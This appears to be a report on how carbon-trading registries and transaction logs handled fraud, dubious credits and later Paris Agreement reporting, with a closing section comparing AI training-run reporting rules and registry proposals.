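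Suspicious trading became visible in late 2008, when several exchanges saw an unprecedented rise in volume, and trade peaked in May 2009. Europol's *Carbon Credit fraud causes more than 5 billion euros damage* (2009) puts the loss at about €5 billion over the 18 months to December 2009 and estimates that fraud accounted for up to 90% of trading in some countries. In the example above, the tax authority loses €2.50 per unit on each round, so a €5 billion loss would take about two billion units' worth of trade. The European scheme had allocated only slightly more units than that, but the fraud could reach this volume because fraudsters traded the same units many times.

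In December 2010, KUNA's *EU Losses 5 Bln Euros Due To VAT-Fraud In Carbon Credits* dated the €5 billion loss to 2010, but the figure is almost certainly the one Europol had published before that year began. In 2015, the European Court of Auditors also put the lost revenue at more than €5 billion, according to the news service Carbon Pulse, and treated the fraud as separate from the thefts and from the reuse of retired credits.

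In the tax fraud, the account owners ordered the transfers themselves, and the registries recorded the correct holders. No registry was breached, so better passwords would not have helped. National treasuries lost money, but no company lost units against its will. After France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Spain changed their tax rules for allowances, trading in those countries fell by up to 90% and the fraud moved elsewhere. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How major banks turned a blind eye to the theft of billions* (2019) traces it from France to the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and then to Germany and Italy.

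The log's transaction counts probably include a good deal of this trade. Europol mentions France and Denmark in describing the peak in trading, and their registries were the busiest that year. Denmark's count fell from 55,123 transactions in the year to October 2010 to 2,148 in the UNFCCC's next figures, which seem to cover the following year. The 2011 suspension explains some of the drop, though it lasted only a few weeks in much of Europe.

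Neither log had a rule against a sudden rise in trading, so a person had to notice it and investigate the cause. By late 2010, EU rules allowed police, tax authorities and Europol to search anonymised data from the European log for suspicious patterns. Registry administrators could also report accounts to the police if their transactions were unusually large or frequent.

Police searched several hundred offices across Europe in 2010 and arrested more than 100 people. In Germany, prosecutors pursued seven employees of Deutsche Bank. In 2016 a court jailed a former regional sales manager for three years and gave five others suspended sentences. The seventh received a caution and a fine. An appeal court overturned one of the suspended sentences. By 2019, nobody from the bank's London trading desk had faced criminal charges.

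## Valid transfers of questionable units

Unlike the thefts and the tax fraud, some disputes were about what the units stood for, even though the rightful holder had ordered the transfer. Suppose a registry records that a Ukrainian coal project earned 10,000 credits, that a German power company bought them and that nobody else holds them. The record can be correct even if the project did not cut emissions. The log could check the credits' history, but it had no information from the mine.

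### Credits for cuts that would have happened anyway

Joint Implementation was the Kyoto scheme that let projects in countries with targets earn credits called emission reduction units. By March 2015 these countries had issued almost 872 million of them, about a third of all Kyoto project credits. Each project was supposed to be "additional", meaning that its emission cuts would not have happened without the scheme. If a factory owner would have replaced an old boiler anyway to save fuel, the resulting cut in emissions is not additional. The number of credits depended on the baseline, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project, so a baseline that was too high produced too many credits.

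*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015), a Stockholm Environment Institute study commissioned by the Austrian, Finnish and Swiss governments, tested these claims. It used a random sample of 60 of the 642 registered projects and programmes. The sample matched the full list's mix of host countries, project types and approval tracks, weighted by expected emission cuts.

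For each project, they read the design document and any audit reports, monitoring reports and approval letters they could find. They compared dates, since credits can hardly have motivated a project that was running years before its owners applied for them. They also examined the owners' arguments, for example that the project would have lost money without credits or was unusual in its industry. They rated each claim of additionality as plausible, questionable or not plausible.

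The claims were not plausible for 43% of the projects, which had earned 73% of the sample's credits, and were questionable for another 12% of the credits. That leaves about 15% of the credits with a plausible claim.

The study also looked more closely at the six project types with the most credits, this time considering baselines as well:

| Project type | Main hosts | Share of all credits | Rating | Main finding |
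|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing fires in coal waste heaps | Ukraine | 26% | Low | The projects' claims implied that they had produced about 30% of Ukraine's coal |
| Energy efficiency in industry and power | Ukraine, Russia | 23% | Questionable | Many projects were profitable without credits |
| Using gas that oil fields would have burned off | Russia | 14% | Low | Most projects started six to nine years before their audit |
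| Gas pipelines and distribution | Ukraine | 10% | Low | Projects started in 2003–2006, but most got their first official endorsement in 2012 |
| Destroying the industrial gases HFC-23 and SF6 | Russia | 7% | Questionable | The cuts were additional, but the baselines were probably far too high |
| Removing nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants | European Union | 5% | High | Owners had no other reason to install the equipment |

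Most of the coal heap projects registered in 2012, at least four years after they had started. Their owners usually argued that the project resembled an approved one, which had relied on its own resemblance to another. Vladyslav Zhezherin, who co-wrote the study, said that some early projects were good but that many of those registered in 2011 and 2012 had clearly not been motivated by credits. "This was like printing money," he told BBC News, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How carbon credit scheme resulted in even more greenhouse gas emissions*. The price of a credit fell from more than €12 in 2010 to less than €0.10 in early 2013, partly because so many came onto the market.

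The ratings are judgements, as Kollmuss and colleagues acknowledge, and they rest on limited public information. The 73% is based on a sample of about 26 projects, some of them very large, so a different sample could have given a noticeably different figure. But the evidence on dates is hard to dismiss, and the coal figure doesn't depend on judging the owners' motives.

A more serious objection is that bad credits should not have mattered. A country had to convert one of its own units for every credit it issued, so issuing credits for a worthless project used up units it might need. Suppose a country has 500 million units and expects to emit 500 million tonnes. If it converts 10 million units into credits for a worthless project and sells them, it is 10 million units short and has to cut emissions elsewhere or buy units from another country. The total for all countries stays the same.

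This defence fails if the country has units to spare. If it emits only 400 million tonnes, it can sell the 10 million credits and still have 90 million more units than it needs. The buyer emits an extra 10 million tonnes, and nobody makes up for it. About 95% of the credits came from countries with a large surplus, mainly Russia and Ukraine. A rough calculation from the study's figures gives:

872 million × 0.73 × 0.95 ≈ 605 million

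This matches the study's estimate that the scheme may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. Russia and Ukraine could have tried to sell their surplus units directly, which would have had the same effect on emissions. But companies in the European Union's scheme could not use ordinary assigned amount units to cover their emissions. They could use project credits, and they used more than 560 million. Converting surplus units into project credits therefore gave Russia and Ukraine access to this market.

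### Who approved the projects

States issued 97% of the credits under the first track, in which the host government approved its own projects. The log could confirm that the state was converting units it had originally issued, but not that the quantity was right. The log also checked for a project number, but it assigned that number itself after the government registered the project, so the number showed only that the government had approved the project.

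The study found significant problems with more than 80% of the credits from Russia and Ukraine, but gave high ratings to 70% of Poland's and 97% of Germany's. Ukraine published most of its project documents, so secrecy does not explain the difference. Governments with a surplus of emission allowances lost little by approving a weak project. Where approval was uncertain, project owners who needed the money from credits could not risk investing, so the scheme may also have attracted owners who did not need it.

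Independent auditors were supposed to catch bad claims before the government approved them. But project owners chose and paid their auditors, and the international supervisory committee that accredited auditors did not monitor their work on first-track projects. One firm, Bureau Veritas, audited projects that earned 78% of all credits. In the sample, claims were implausible for 77% of the projects whose designs it had approved and 12% of those approved by other auditors. Its share of the work grew towards the end of the period, when many of the weakest projects registered, so part of this gap may reflect which projects it audited.

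Under the second track, the supervisory committee oversaw the auditors and could review their findings. Project types that the study rated highly produced a larger share of second-track credits than of first-track credits. Stricter oversight may have improved the projects, but owners with weak claims also had good reason to choose the first track, and many projects switched to it once it opened. The committee rarely intervened. It reviewed nine of 52 project designs and rejected one. It reviewed only one of 129 reports of emission cuts and rejected none.

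### Hungary's used credits

In Hungary the dispute was over whether companies had already used the credits. Under the European scheme, a company used units by surrendering them to its government to cover its emissions, whereas a government used them under the Kyoto Protocol by retiring them to meet its target.

When a company surrendered a project credit under the European registry regulation, the credit only moved to the government's holding account. The government then had to retire the same number of Kyoto units each year, but it could choose which type. Hungary had a surplus of about 140 million assigned amount units, so it could retire those and keep the credits. At the end of 2010, its retirement account held 49,638,997 assigned amount units and no project credits, according to UNFCCC data.

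Climate Action Network's *Banking of AAU Surpluses Considered Harmful* (2010) accepts that the swap was not in itself illegal. The credits sold for slightly more than assigned amount units and came with fewer conditions on how the government spent the money. The Kyoto accounts still balanced, since Hungary retired one unit for each credit it kept and a buyer outside the European scheme could use each credit once. Climate Action Network worried that governments could undermine the European carbon price by doing this on a large scale. In March 2010, European governments held about 100 million used credits, according to ENN's *Used CO2*.

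*Jelentés* (Környezetvédelmi és Vízügyi Minisztérium, 2010) is the Hungarian environment ministry's own account to a parliamentary committee. In November 2008, Deutsche Bank's Budapest office suggested selling the credits. It also supplied a law firm's opinion that this would comply with EU law. In October 2009, the bank offered to sell about 1.74 million of them on an exchange for a 6% commission. On 18 December, before any sale, the administrator of the European log announced a new check that would stop companies from surrendering a credit twice. The ministry noted that the regulation did not explicitly mention such a check, but decided to sell only outside the European scheme.

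That restriction lowered the price. In January 2010, a Japanese trading house agreed to pay €8.25 per credit when the exchange price was €11.75, though the ministry later turned to better offers. Anyone who bought the discounted credits could profit by reselling them to someone who thought they were still usable in Europe.

In March the ministry sold about 800,000 credits. The buyer, Hungarian Energy Power, paid between €9 and €9.50 each and resold them to Microdyne, a London trading company, according to *Japanese firms eye Hungarys CO credits* (2010). REKK's *The recycled CER cabaret* (2010) notes that the ministry's contract barred the credits from returning to the European scheme. A source at Microdyne told Corporate Watch that the firm and its client both knew companies had already surrendered the credits. Even so, 7,000 of them soon appeared on the Paris exchange BlueNext, which suspended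 trading for immediate delivery in credits of this type.

For the log, these were ordinary credits in a government's holding account. Nobody had cancelled or retired them, and surrender was a European category that the Kyoto checks did not cover. The UN's annual assessment of Hungary's registry did not flag the sale either. Nagata (2011), in *Standard Independent Assessment Report*, found that Hungary's figures for 2010 agreed with the log's and that the log had identified no discrepancy. (One line of the form does record a discrepancy, without explaining it.)

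The European Commission was responsible for the integrity of the European scheme, and the new check in its log protected the scheme's emissions limit by preventing companies from covering a second tonne with a used credit. Buyers could still pay for a credit and discover later that they could not surrender it. Sartor (2011), in *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS*, attributes the problem to a legal loophole that let used credits back into companies' accounts. He does not consider the affair technically a fraud, but thinks someone in the chain of sales acted dishonestly.

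Member states approved a change in April 2010, and it appeared in the regulation that October. The regulation (European Commission, 2010) bars anyone from surrendering a project credit twice or moving a surrendered one back into a company's or trader's account in the European scheme. Governments may transfer surrendered credits only to a retirement account.

### Slovakia's sale to Interblue

Slovakia sold assigned amount units, which it had received as part of its target, so there was no project whose results anyone could doubt. In late 2008 its environment ministry sold 15 million surplus units to Interblue Group, a little-known American company, for €5.05 each, or €75.75 million in total. According to The Slovak Spectator (2011), Interblue had been founded just before the contract, and its registered address was a lock-up garage in Washington State. It immediately resold the units for €8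 or more. At €8, its gross profit would have been:

15 million × (€8.00 − €5.05) = €44.25 million

There was no tender or auction, and the minister refused to disclose the price. Transparency International's *Emission Trading Scandal in Slovakia* puts it at half the market price and reports that journalists later found that an Interblue manager had once worked at the ministry. Balogová (2010) reports that neighbouring countries had sold their units for much more, and that the American company had ceased to exist by January 2010, leaving the ministry to deal with a successor.

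Interblue had also promised a bonus of €15 million, or €1 per unit, if Slovakia carried out environmental projects. In March 2010 the anti-corruption group Fair-Play Alliance complained that the minister could not account for his efforts to collect it, as The Slovak Spectator (2010) reported. Even with the bonus, Slovakia would have received only €6.05 per unit.

The special prosecutor eventually rejected a criminal complaint against Interblue. According to SITA's *Prosecution dismisses motion against Interblue Group*, the prosecution agreed that the contract had been very bad for Slovakia from the start, but found that this did not prove intent to defraud the state. It also rejected the argument that thermal insulation projects did not qualify for the bonus.

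A transfer proposal contained no price, so the log could not have flagged the low price in this one. The log also had no information on who owned Interblue, how the ministry had chosen it or what Slovakia would do with the money. It could only run its usual checks on Slovakia's holdings, eligibility and reserve. The Slovak government, parliament and prosecutors were responsible for everything else. The United States had no Kyoto registry, so Interblue would also have needed an account in another country's registry, and that country's government could have asked who was behind the company.

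### Was unit quality the log's job?

A defender of the log could say that in all three cases it worked as governments had specified. It had no inspectors and no authority to investigate a coal heap or a ministry's contract.

But checks 73 and 87 in UNFCCC's 2005 list did enforce other people's judgements about projects, by limiting the credits from developing countries and from second-track projects. Governments could have required an outside limit on credits from first-track projects too, but they chose to trust any state that met the eligibility criteria. Most of these criteria concerned the state's emissions inventory and registry, so a state could meet all of them and still approve worthless projects. The defence is therefore valid for the log, but it doesn't excuse the governments that designed the system around it.

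A figure from an outside source would not necessarily have been accurate. The supervisory committee let nearly every audit stand, so check 87 mostly held states to numbers from auditors whom the projects had paid. Similarly, a log of training runs could enforce an inspector's figure for the computation used, but that figure would be only as accurate as the inspection.

Expert reviewers could correct errors in Slovakia's inventory or in the calculation of its assigned amount, but they could not lower a target because it was too easy to meet. The surplus that Slovakia sold resulted from the target that governments had negotiated in 1997.

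Hungary's used credits were the easiest of the three problems to fix, because a European database already recorded their use, which the log did not. Once European law required governments to retire surrendered credits, the log's existing check on retired units could block their resale without a software change. The check worked only after the government had moved the credits to its retirement account, so European rules still had to prevent a sale before then.

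## Later designs in the European Union and under the Paris Agreement

Two later systems depart from the Kyoto arrangement. The European Union put its national registries on a single system that the European Commission runs. Under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, each state chooses its own registry. The UNFCCC secretariat checks trades between states afterwards, using the states' reports.

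### One registry for Europe

The Union decided to centralise its registries well before the thefts of January 2011. In April 2009, nine months before the first phishing emails reached account holders, Directive 2009/29/EC provided for a single registry to hold allowances issued from 2012 onwards. According to the UNFCCC, an impact statement from 2010 concluded that the registries involved would need new certification before they could use the Kyoto log again.

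The same directive replaced the member states' separate emissions caps with one cap for the whole Union from 2013. New allowances also stopped being Kyoto units that year, which removed much of the reason to keep them in national databases.

The thefts strengthened the case for a single system. The Commission could improve the login for every account holder at once, instead of relying on each government to pay for its own security. But a successful attack could now affect every account holder too.

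The Commission postponed the launch of the shared system from January 2012 to early summer. Testers tried an unfinished version of the software with the Kyoto log in December 2011 and repeated the main tests in April. They also checked that each country's registry remained distinct within the system, as the Marrakesh rules required. On 19 June 2012, 29 registries, including the European Community's, began operating on the system. The UNFCCC reported that significantly fewer transactions went through the Kyoto log afterwards.

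National administrators lost control of the software but kept most of their dealings with firms. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 389/2013* (2013) makes a central administrator at the Commission responsible for keeping the registry available. National administrators still decide whether to open an account and check the people who will use it, and they can suspend those people's access. A Swedish steelmaker, for example, applies to the Swedish Energy Agency for an account on a system that the Commission runs.

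The Union also kept its transaction log, which still checks the transactions that the registry proposes. The European Commission regulation describes the log as independent, but the Commission is responsible for both systems, so the log is a check on the registry's software and records more than on the institution that runs them.

### Security after the thefts

The Commission adopted a new registry regulation in November 2011, ten months after the thefts. Its chapter *Technical requirements of the registries system* provides for a second form of authentication at login. At first, users received a code by text message. A mobile app replaced the text messages in 2021, according to the Swedish Energy Agency's *Logging in to the Union Registry*.

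A second login step stops a thief who has only a password, which was all the thieves in Germany needed in 2010. It gives less protection against a fake website that asks for both the password and the code from the second step and uses them immediately. In January 2026 the Czech administrator, OTE, told account holders they could now log in with a security key or the fingerprint or face recognition on their own device. OTE's *Access to the Union Registry using the Trusted Platform authentication method* (2026) describes better protection against phishing as the main benefit.

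The rules also limit what someone can do after logging in. The Swedish Energy Agency's *Trusted accounts* explains that the accounts of factories and power plants can send allowances only to accounts on a list the holder has approved in advance, unless the holder has applied for wider permission. When one representative adds an account to the list, a second must approve it. The holder must then wait four business days before sending anything there, and the wait can start and end only during the registry's opening hours.

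Trading accounts can send units to accounts that are not on their trusted account list, but these transfers take longer. An older version of the Swedish Energy Agency's guidance, *The Trusted account list*, says that transfers to trusted accounts were immediate between 10:00 and 16:00 on working days. Individuals with Kyoto Protocol accounts had to wait seven working days after adding a trusted account, instead of four.

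The hackers who stole Holcim's allowances transferred them on Tuesday, 16 November 2010. Under the later rules, they would first have had to add the receiving accounts to Holcim's list and get past a second representative. Even if they had managed both by noon that day, they could not have sent anything until noon the following Monday. But the wait helps only if someone notices the new entry. On Wednesday, 24 November, two days after the wait would have ended, Holcim asked the Commission to have the units frozen, though it may have discovered the theft earlier.

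The 2013 regulation also requires evidence of identity and a criminal record check for the people who will operate an account. Administrators can refuse an applicant under investigation for fraud involving allowances. They can also block access to particular units for a limited time if they suspect that a transaction was fraudulent, a power that the Commission had told Holcim it did not have. But someone who buys a stolen allowance in good faith becomes its full owner, so the victim has to act before the thief sells it to such a buyer.

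The registry's login checks cannot confirm who is using an account. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/1122* (2019) allows an administrator to assume that anyone who logs in successfully is the authorised representative, unless the representative has reported a security problem and asked for new credentials. Companies therefore have a strong reason to report a stolen login immediately.

### What the auditors found

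In *The integrity and implementation of the EU ETS* (2015), the European Court of Auditors, the Union's external auditor, found significant weaknesses in how the scheme had worked between 2008 and 2012, and problems with the rules meant to protect the market. Market oversight, the legal status of allowances and the systems for processing basic information all needed improvement. The Court also wanted member states to apply controls and penalties more firmly.

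Carbon Pulse reported that they were more positive about the new security measures, which had helped protect the market from abuse, but wanted further improvements. The criticism of 2008 to 2012 is weak evidence about the single registry, which opened only in mid-2012. The legal status of allowances was a different kind of problem, which no registry software could settle.

In January 2018 allowances became financial instruments under EU law, which brought trades for immediate delivery under the same market abuse rules as other financial trading. This helps supervisors investigate manipulation. The legal status of allowances as property still depends partly on national law. The registry rules have also changed, with the 2019 regulation and the stronger forms of login.

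### Targets of many shapes

Every Kyoto target set one number of tonnes for a fixed period, which the secretariat could enter in a database and enforce through the log. Under the Paris Agreement, each state writes its own target, called a nationally determined contribution. Some targets cover several years and others only one, such as 2030. No state receives a stock of units at the start.

States can still trade emission cuts under the Paris Agreement. If a project in one country cuts emissions, that country can authorise another to count the cut towards its own target. The treaty's term for what they trade is an internationally transferred mitigation outcome. Most are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, but states can also use other units, such as megawatt hours of renewable electricity.

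Both states make a "corresponding adjustment" to their accounts so that the same emission cut is not counted twice. If Ghana sells Switzerland 10,000 tonnes of emission cuts, Ghana adds 10,000 tonnes to the emissions it compares with its target, and Switzerland subtracts 10,000 tonnes from its own.

Targets for a single year complicate this. Suppose a state has a target only for 2030 and sells 10,000 tonnes a year from 2021 to 2030. It has sold 100,000 tonnes in total, but only its emissions in 2030 count. Under one of the permitted methods, it adds the yearly average to its emissions for that year:

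100,000 ÷ 10 = 10,000 tonnes

A state that sold all 100,000 tonnes in 2022 would arrive at the same adjustment, even though its yearly sales were far from the average. The alternative is to set an emissions path or budget for the whole period and adjust against it every year. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2023) shows that in November 2022 governments were still asking for detailed guidance on both methods, including a way to measure how far yearly sales differ from the average.

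A check like Kyoto's commitment period reserve would be hard to apply to such targets, because a state has no assigned amount and holds no stock of units representing its whole allowance that could be compared with a minimum.

### National registries and the international one

A state that trades outcomes must have a registry or access to one. The registry must record each step, from authorisation through to use or cancellation, and give every outcome a unique identifier. The identifier includes at least the cooperative programme, the original registry, the first state to transfer the outcome, a serial number and the year of the emission cut.

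A government can meet this requirement with a national registry, the international registry that the UNFCCC is developing, or another registry it can access, according to the Pacific Alliance's *Establishment of registries or other digital infrastructure* (2026), a guide from a Latin American trade bloc. The registries don't have to be able to exchange data, but if they can, the states have to follow standards that keep their records consistent and prevent either side from later denying that a transfer took place.

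The international registry is a shared system with a separate section for each state that uses it. The secretariat maintains the software, and each state decides which companies may open accounts in its section. The registry is closer to the European Union's single registry than to the Kyoto log, except that its use is optional for states.

By October 2025, 61 states had given the secretariat non-binding answers about which registry arrangements they might want. According to UNFCCC's *Implementation of the guidance on cooperative approaches* (2025), 38 preferred a section in the international registry and 27 were interested in connecting their own registry. Some gave more than one answer, and 16 asked for help setting up a national registry. The shared system was probably the most popular option because it saves small countries the cost of building and protecting their own.

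Governments limited the secretariat's authority over states that build their own registries. In November 2024 they agreed that its help would not involve the treaty's governing body guiding or supervising national registries. The same decision, published by UNFCCC, states that the secretariat's registry services are not an endorsement of the outcomes that states issue through them. A weak project could therefore be recorded correctly, as happened in Ukraine under Kyoto.

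### One transfer and its reporting

Ghana and Switzerland have a joint programme to promote rice farming with lower emissions. Suppose that Ghana sells Switzerland 10,000 tonnes from it in January 2027, and that each country uses its own registry. The sale and its reporting would go roughly as follows:

1. The two governments authorise the trade. They name the programme, the permitted uses, the registries and the years in which the emission cuts took place, among other details. Each also submits an initial report on its target and its arrangements for trading.
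2. Ghana's registry assigns identifiers to the outcomes and records their transfer, and Switzerland's records their arrival. Neither has to wait for the secretariat's approval.
3. By 15 April 2028, both governments submit their transactions for 2027 in a common electronic format. UNFCCC (2022) gives this deadline for annual information.
4. The secretariat enters the submissions in the Article 6 database, named after the part of the treaty on cooperation between states. Automated checks look for missing information and compare what Ghana says it sent with what Switzerland says it received.
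5. By 31 December 2028, both governments include the trade and their corresponding adjustments in the progress report that they owe every two years. Gender Climate Tracker's *Guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6, paragraph 2* reproduces the rule that sets this deadline. Experts then review what the governments have reported.

No one outside the two countries has to compare their records until the fourth step. For a sale in early January, that could be 15 months after the transfer. Kyoto's log checked each transfer before it was complete, usually within seconds.

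If Switzerland reported only 9,000 tonnes, the secretariat would publish the result as "Checked, inconsistencies identified". The government at fault would have to submit corrected information, and the secretariat would repeat the check until the figures agreed. If Switzerland had not reported at all, the secretariat would publish that the information was not available. Governments can also run a voluntary check on a draft before they submit it, which should catch many simple mistakes.

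The comparison works because two governments describe the same event separately. It would miss an error that both had copied from the same contract. Judging from the two designs, a similar check might suit training runs better than Kyoto's approval process. If a company in one country trained a model in another, both governments could report the run, and a central body could compare the reports without delaying the training.

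### What the system can block and what it can flag

The secretariat can publish a problem with a trade between two national registries but cannot stop the transfer. It has more control inside the international registry. According to UNFCCC's *International registry and additional registry services (ARS)*, account holders there can transfer outcomes only between accounts linked to the same cooperative programme, and companies need their government's authorisation to hold an account. The software can presumably also block transfers of outcomes that an account does not hold.

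| Problem | Kyoto log | Paris system, for trades between national registries |
|---|---|---|
| The seller does not hold the units | Rejected the transfer | National registries may stop it; the secretariat can only flag it later |
| The sale would leave the seller short of its minimum holding | Rejected the transfer | No equivalent minimum |
| The state has serious reporting problems | Rejected its transfers abroad if the Compliance Committee had suspended it | Public notice and recommendations |
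| A project has earned too many credits | Enforced an outside limit for some types of project | Experts can question the reporting but not whether the project is appropriate |

Under the 2024 rules, when the automated check flags an inconsistency that would affect a state's emissions accounts, states are asked not to use the outcomes concerned towards their targets. The database cannot enforce this request. The public flag may have more effect in practice, since a buyer has little reason to pay for an outcome it may be unable to use.

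Expert reviewers can label a problem significant, persistent or both. The secretariat then publishes how long the problem has lasted and whether the government has responded. It also notifies the annual meeting of governments if the problem affects the emissions accounts. The lead reviewers can also contact the treaty's compliance committee. But the 2022 rules require reviews to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and bar reviewers from judging whether a target, a programme or an authorisation is adequate.

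Even this mild procedure caused some friction. The first reviews took place in October 2024 and covered Ghana, Guyana, Suriname, Switzerland, Thailand and Vanuatu. The five reports ready a year later listed inconsistencies in how governments described their authorisation and tracking arrangements, their method for corresponding adjustments and the environmental quality of their programmes. Most were gaps in explanation, and none was evidence that anyone had counted a tonne twice. The Oxford Smith School reports that the number of inconsistencies still concerned some governments.

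At their meeting in Belém in November 2025, governments urged one another to fix the problems and asked reviewers to explain their findings more clearly. They also noted that the system was still in its early stages, as the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* records.

Checking trades afterwards has advantages unrelated to weak enforcement. An outage at the secretariat need not delay a trade between two national registries, whereas an outage of the Kyoto log stopped trade everywhere. Targets also take so many forms that a central system would often have no agreed figure to check a proposed trade against. It could still verify who held a mitigation outcome, so the variety of targets doesn't fully explain why governments gave up approval in advance. Their insistence on national control probably explains much of the rest.

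### Where the Paris system stood in late 2026

Governments had asked for the international registry by 2024 and for a first version of the full reporting platform by June 2025. The secretariat missed both dates. In October 2025 it was still using an interim platform and did not have the money to start buying the full one. It had built a tool to check whether submissions had the right structure and content, and was about to start on the checks for inconsistencies in what states had reported. Only four states had submitted annual information by mid-November, so there was little to compare.

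A shortage of money was a large part of the problem. The Paris system depends on voluntary contributions rather than annual fees like those for the Kyoto log. Governments noted in Belém that funding for work on this part of the treaty was $8.0 million short for 2024 and 2025, and that the work would need another $14.1 million over the following two years.

Work on the registry itself began in January 2026 under a contract that the United Nations Development Programme had helped to arrange. A test version was ready in April. In a demonstration that May, UNFCCC's *Article 6.2 International Registry and Additional Registry Services (ARS)* (2026) listed the test version's limits: it had no separate sections for different states, could not connect to other registries and relied on manual records of first transfers.

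The secretariat introduced the first version of the international registry on 16 November 2026, in what it called a soft launch. States can now apply for a section, which the secretariat opens provisionally, pending any identity checks. The registry's web page still lists requests for additional users and new accounts as "coming soon".

The UNFCCC's *Development of Paris Agreement Article 6 registry infrastructure begins* (2026) includes a central hub among the planned components, much as the New Delhi decision did in 2002. The secretariat plans to deliver the hub, which would connect the registries, after they are in operation. The UNFCCC describes it only as a way for registries to exchange data securely and consistently, whereas the Kyoto hub also approved transactions.

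Demand for trading is likely to grow. By June 2026, nearly 77% of the treaty's parties had said in their latest targets that they intended to use Article 6, according to UNFCCC (2026). Until the hub is ready, states with their own registries will have to arrange any connections themselves or record each side of a trade separately.

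## Current rules and proposals for reporting AI training runs

A central log of training runs would have to build on what companies and governments already report. The European Union, California and China all require some reporting on advanced AI, and New York will too when its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of these reports cover a finished model or an incident. No government seems to keep a record of every large training run on its territory.

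### What governments collect now

Among current rules, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring reports of training runs. It covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task. If training such a model takes more than 10^25 FLOP, the company that provides it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that total, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, so they will often know before training ends, and the Commission could hear about a model during the run.

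Under the EU AI Act, a company notifies the European Commission directly, without going through a national registry. The notice identifies a model rather than a training run, so a large run that never led to a product for the European market might leave no record. The Act presumes that a model above its training-compute threshold poses "systemic risk", but the company can argue that its model does not. The Commission can also apply the rules for systemic-risk models to a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough.

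California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The total includes later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law applies to a company once it starts training a frontier model, but the company does not have to tell the state that it has started.

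New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold after amendments that brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline than California's law for reporting incidents, and the reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the US Commerce Department about training runs of more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports on runs planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had adopted the rule, and no comparable federal requirement seems to have replaced it.

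Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drafted a federal AI safety bill. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company's head of federal affairs said it had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. The draft is a proposal and imposes no legal duties.

Under Chinese rules from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The filing requirement does not depend on how much computation the model used, and the rules do not apply to a model that a company develops but never offers to the public.

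| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Timing | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model provider to the European Commission | Over 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or knowing that the model will pass it | Model, possibly still in training |
| EU AI Act | Same provider to the Commission's AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Incident |
| California | Developer to the public | Release of a model above 10^26 operations | By the release date | Finished model |
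| California | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Incident |
| New York, from 2027 | Large developer to the Department of Financial Services | Safety incident involving a model above 10^26 operations | 72 hours | Incident |
| China | Service provider to the Cyberspace Administration | Public service that could influence opinion | Normally before launch | Finished model and service |

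Incident reports can't replace a record of training runs, because they are made only after something has gone wrong. Incident reporting also has gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found no duty in the Californian and European rules to report near misses, and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

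Most other governments have little they could pass on to a central log. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and outside the EU, none required a model developer to have its model evaluated.

Training is much more concentrated than emissions were, though, so a system for AI could cover most large runs with far fewer national registries than Kyoto's 38, if the United States and China each had one.

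### Four proposals and their reporting routes

Researchers have proposed several ways to collect more information about AI training runs. The proposals differ in who sends the report, who receives it and whether anyone has to wait for an answer.

| Proposal | Who reports | Who receives the report | Subject | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence Analysis | Developers | Their national government | Finished models | Before public release, then a review twice a year |
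| Belfield | Companies | Their national government, with an international agency monitoring its rules | Training runs, large data centres and safety tests | Before a frontier run |
| Centre for Future Generations | Owners of large computing clusters | An international registry | Clusters, their users and types of use | No fixed interval |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | States | An international agency | Training runs | Before the run starts |

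*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes that each government keep a confidential national registry of frontier models. A developer would register a model before releasing it to the public. The entry would include the model's size, the computation used in training and afterwards, the type and source of the training data, the hardware, the security measures and the results of any safety tests. Twice a year, the developer would have to update the entry or confirm that it was still correct.

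The registry would not license models, so developers would only have to submit a complete entry. Governments could fine a developer a percentage of its turnover for failing to register. Businesses that use a frontier model would also have to verify that it was registered, so the developer of an unregistered model would lose its customers. Kyoto's Compliance Committee had similar leverage when it suspended a state from trading. But a company that kept a model for its own use would have no outside customers to lose, and developers would have to register a model only before releasing it publicly.

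McKernon and colleagues want national registries to follow international standards so that the registries can work together, but they do not propose a central log. Their plan would supply the national half of a hybrid registry. A government could start its national registry alone and agree on a common format with other governments later.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes adding an international body to domestic regulation. Companies would notify their own government before a frontier training run. In time they might also have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval, as is required for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Auditors could check anonymised reports on chip use at the largest data centres for undeclared runs.

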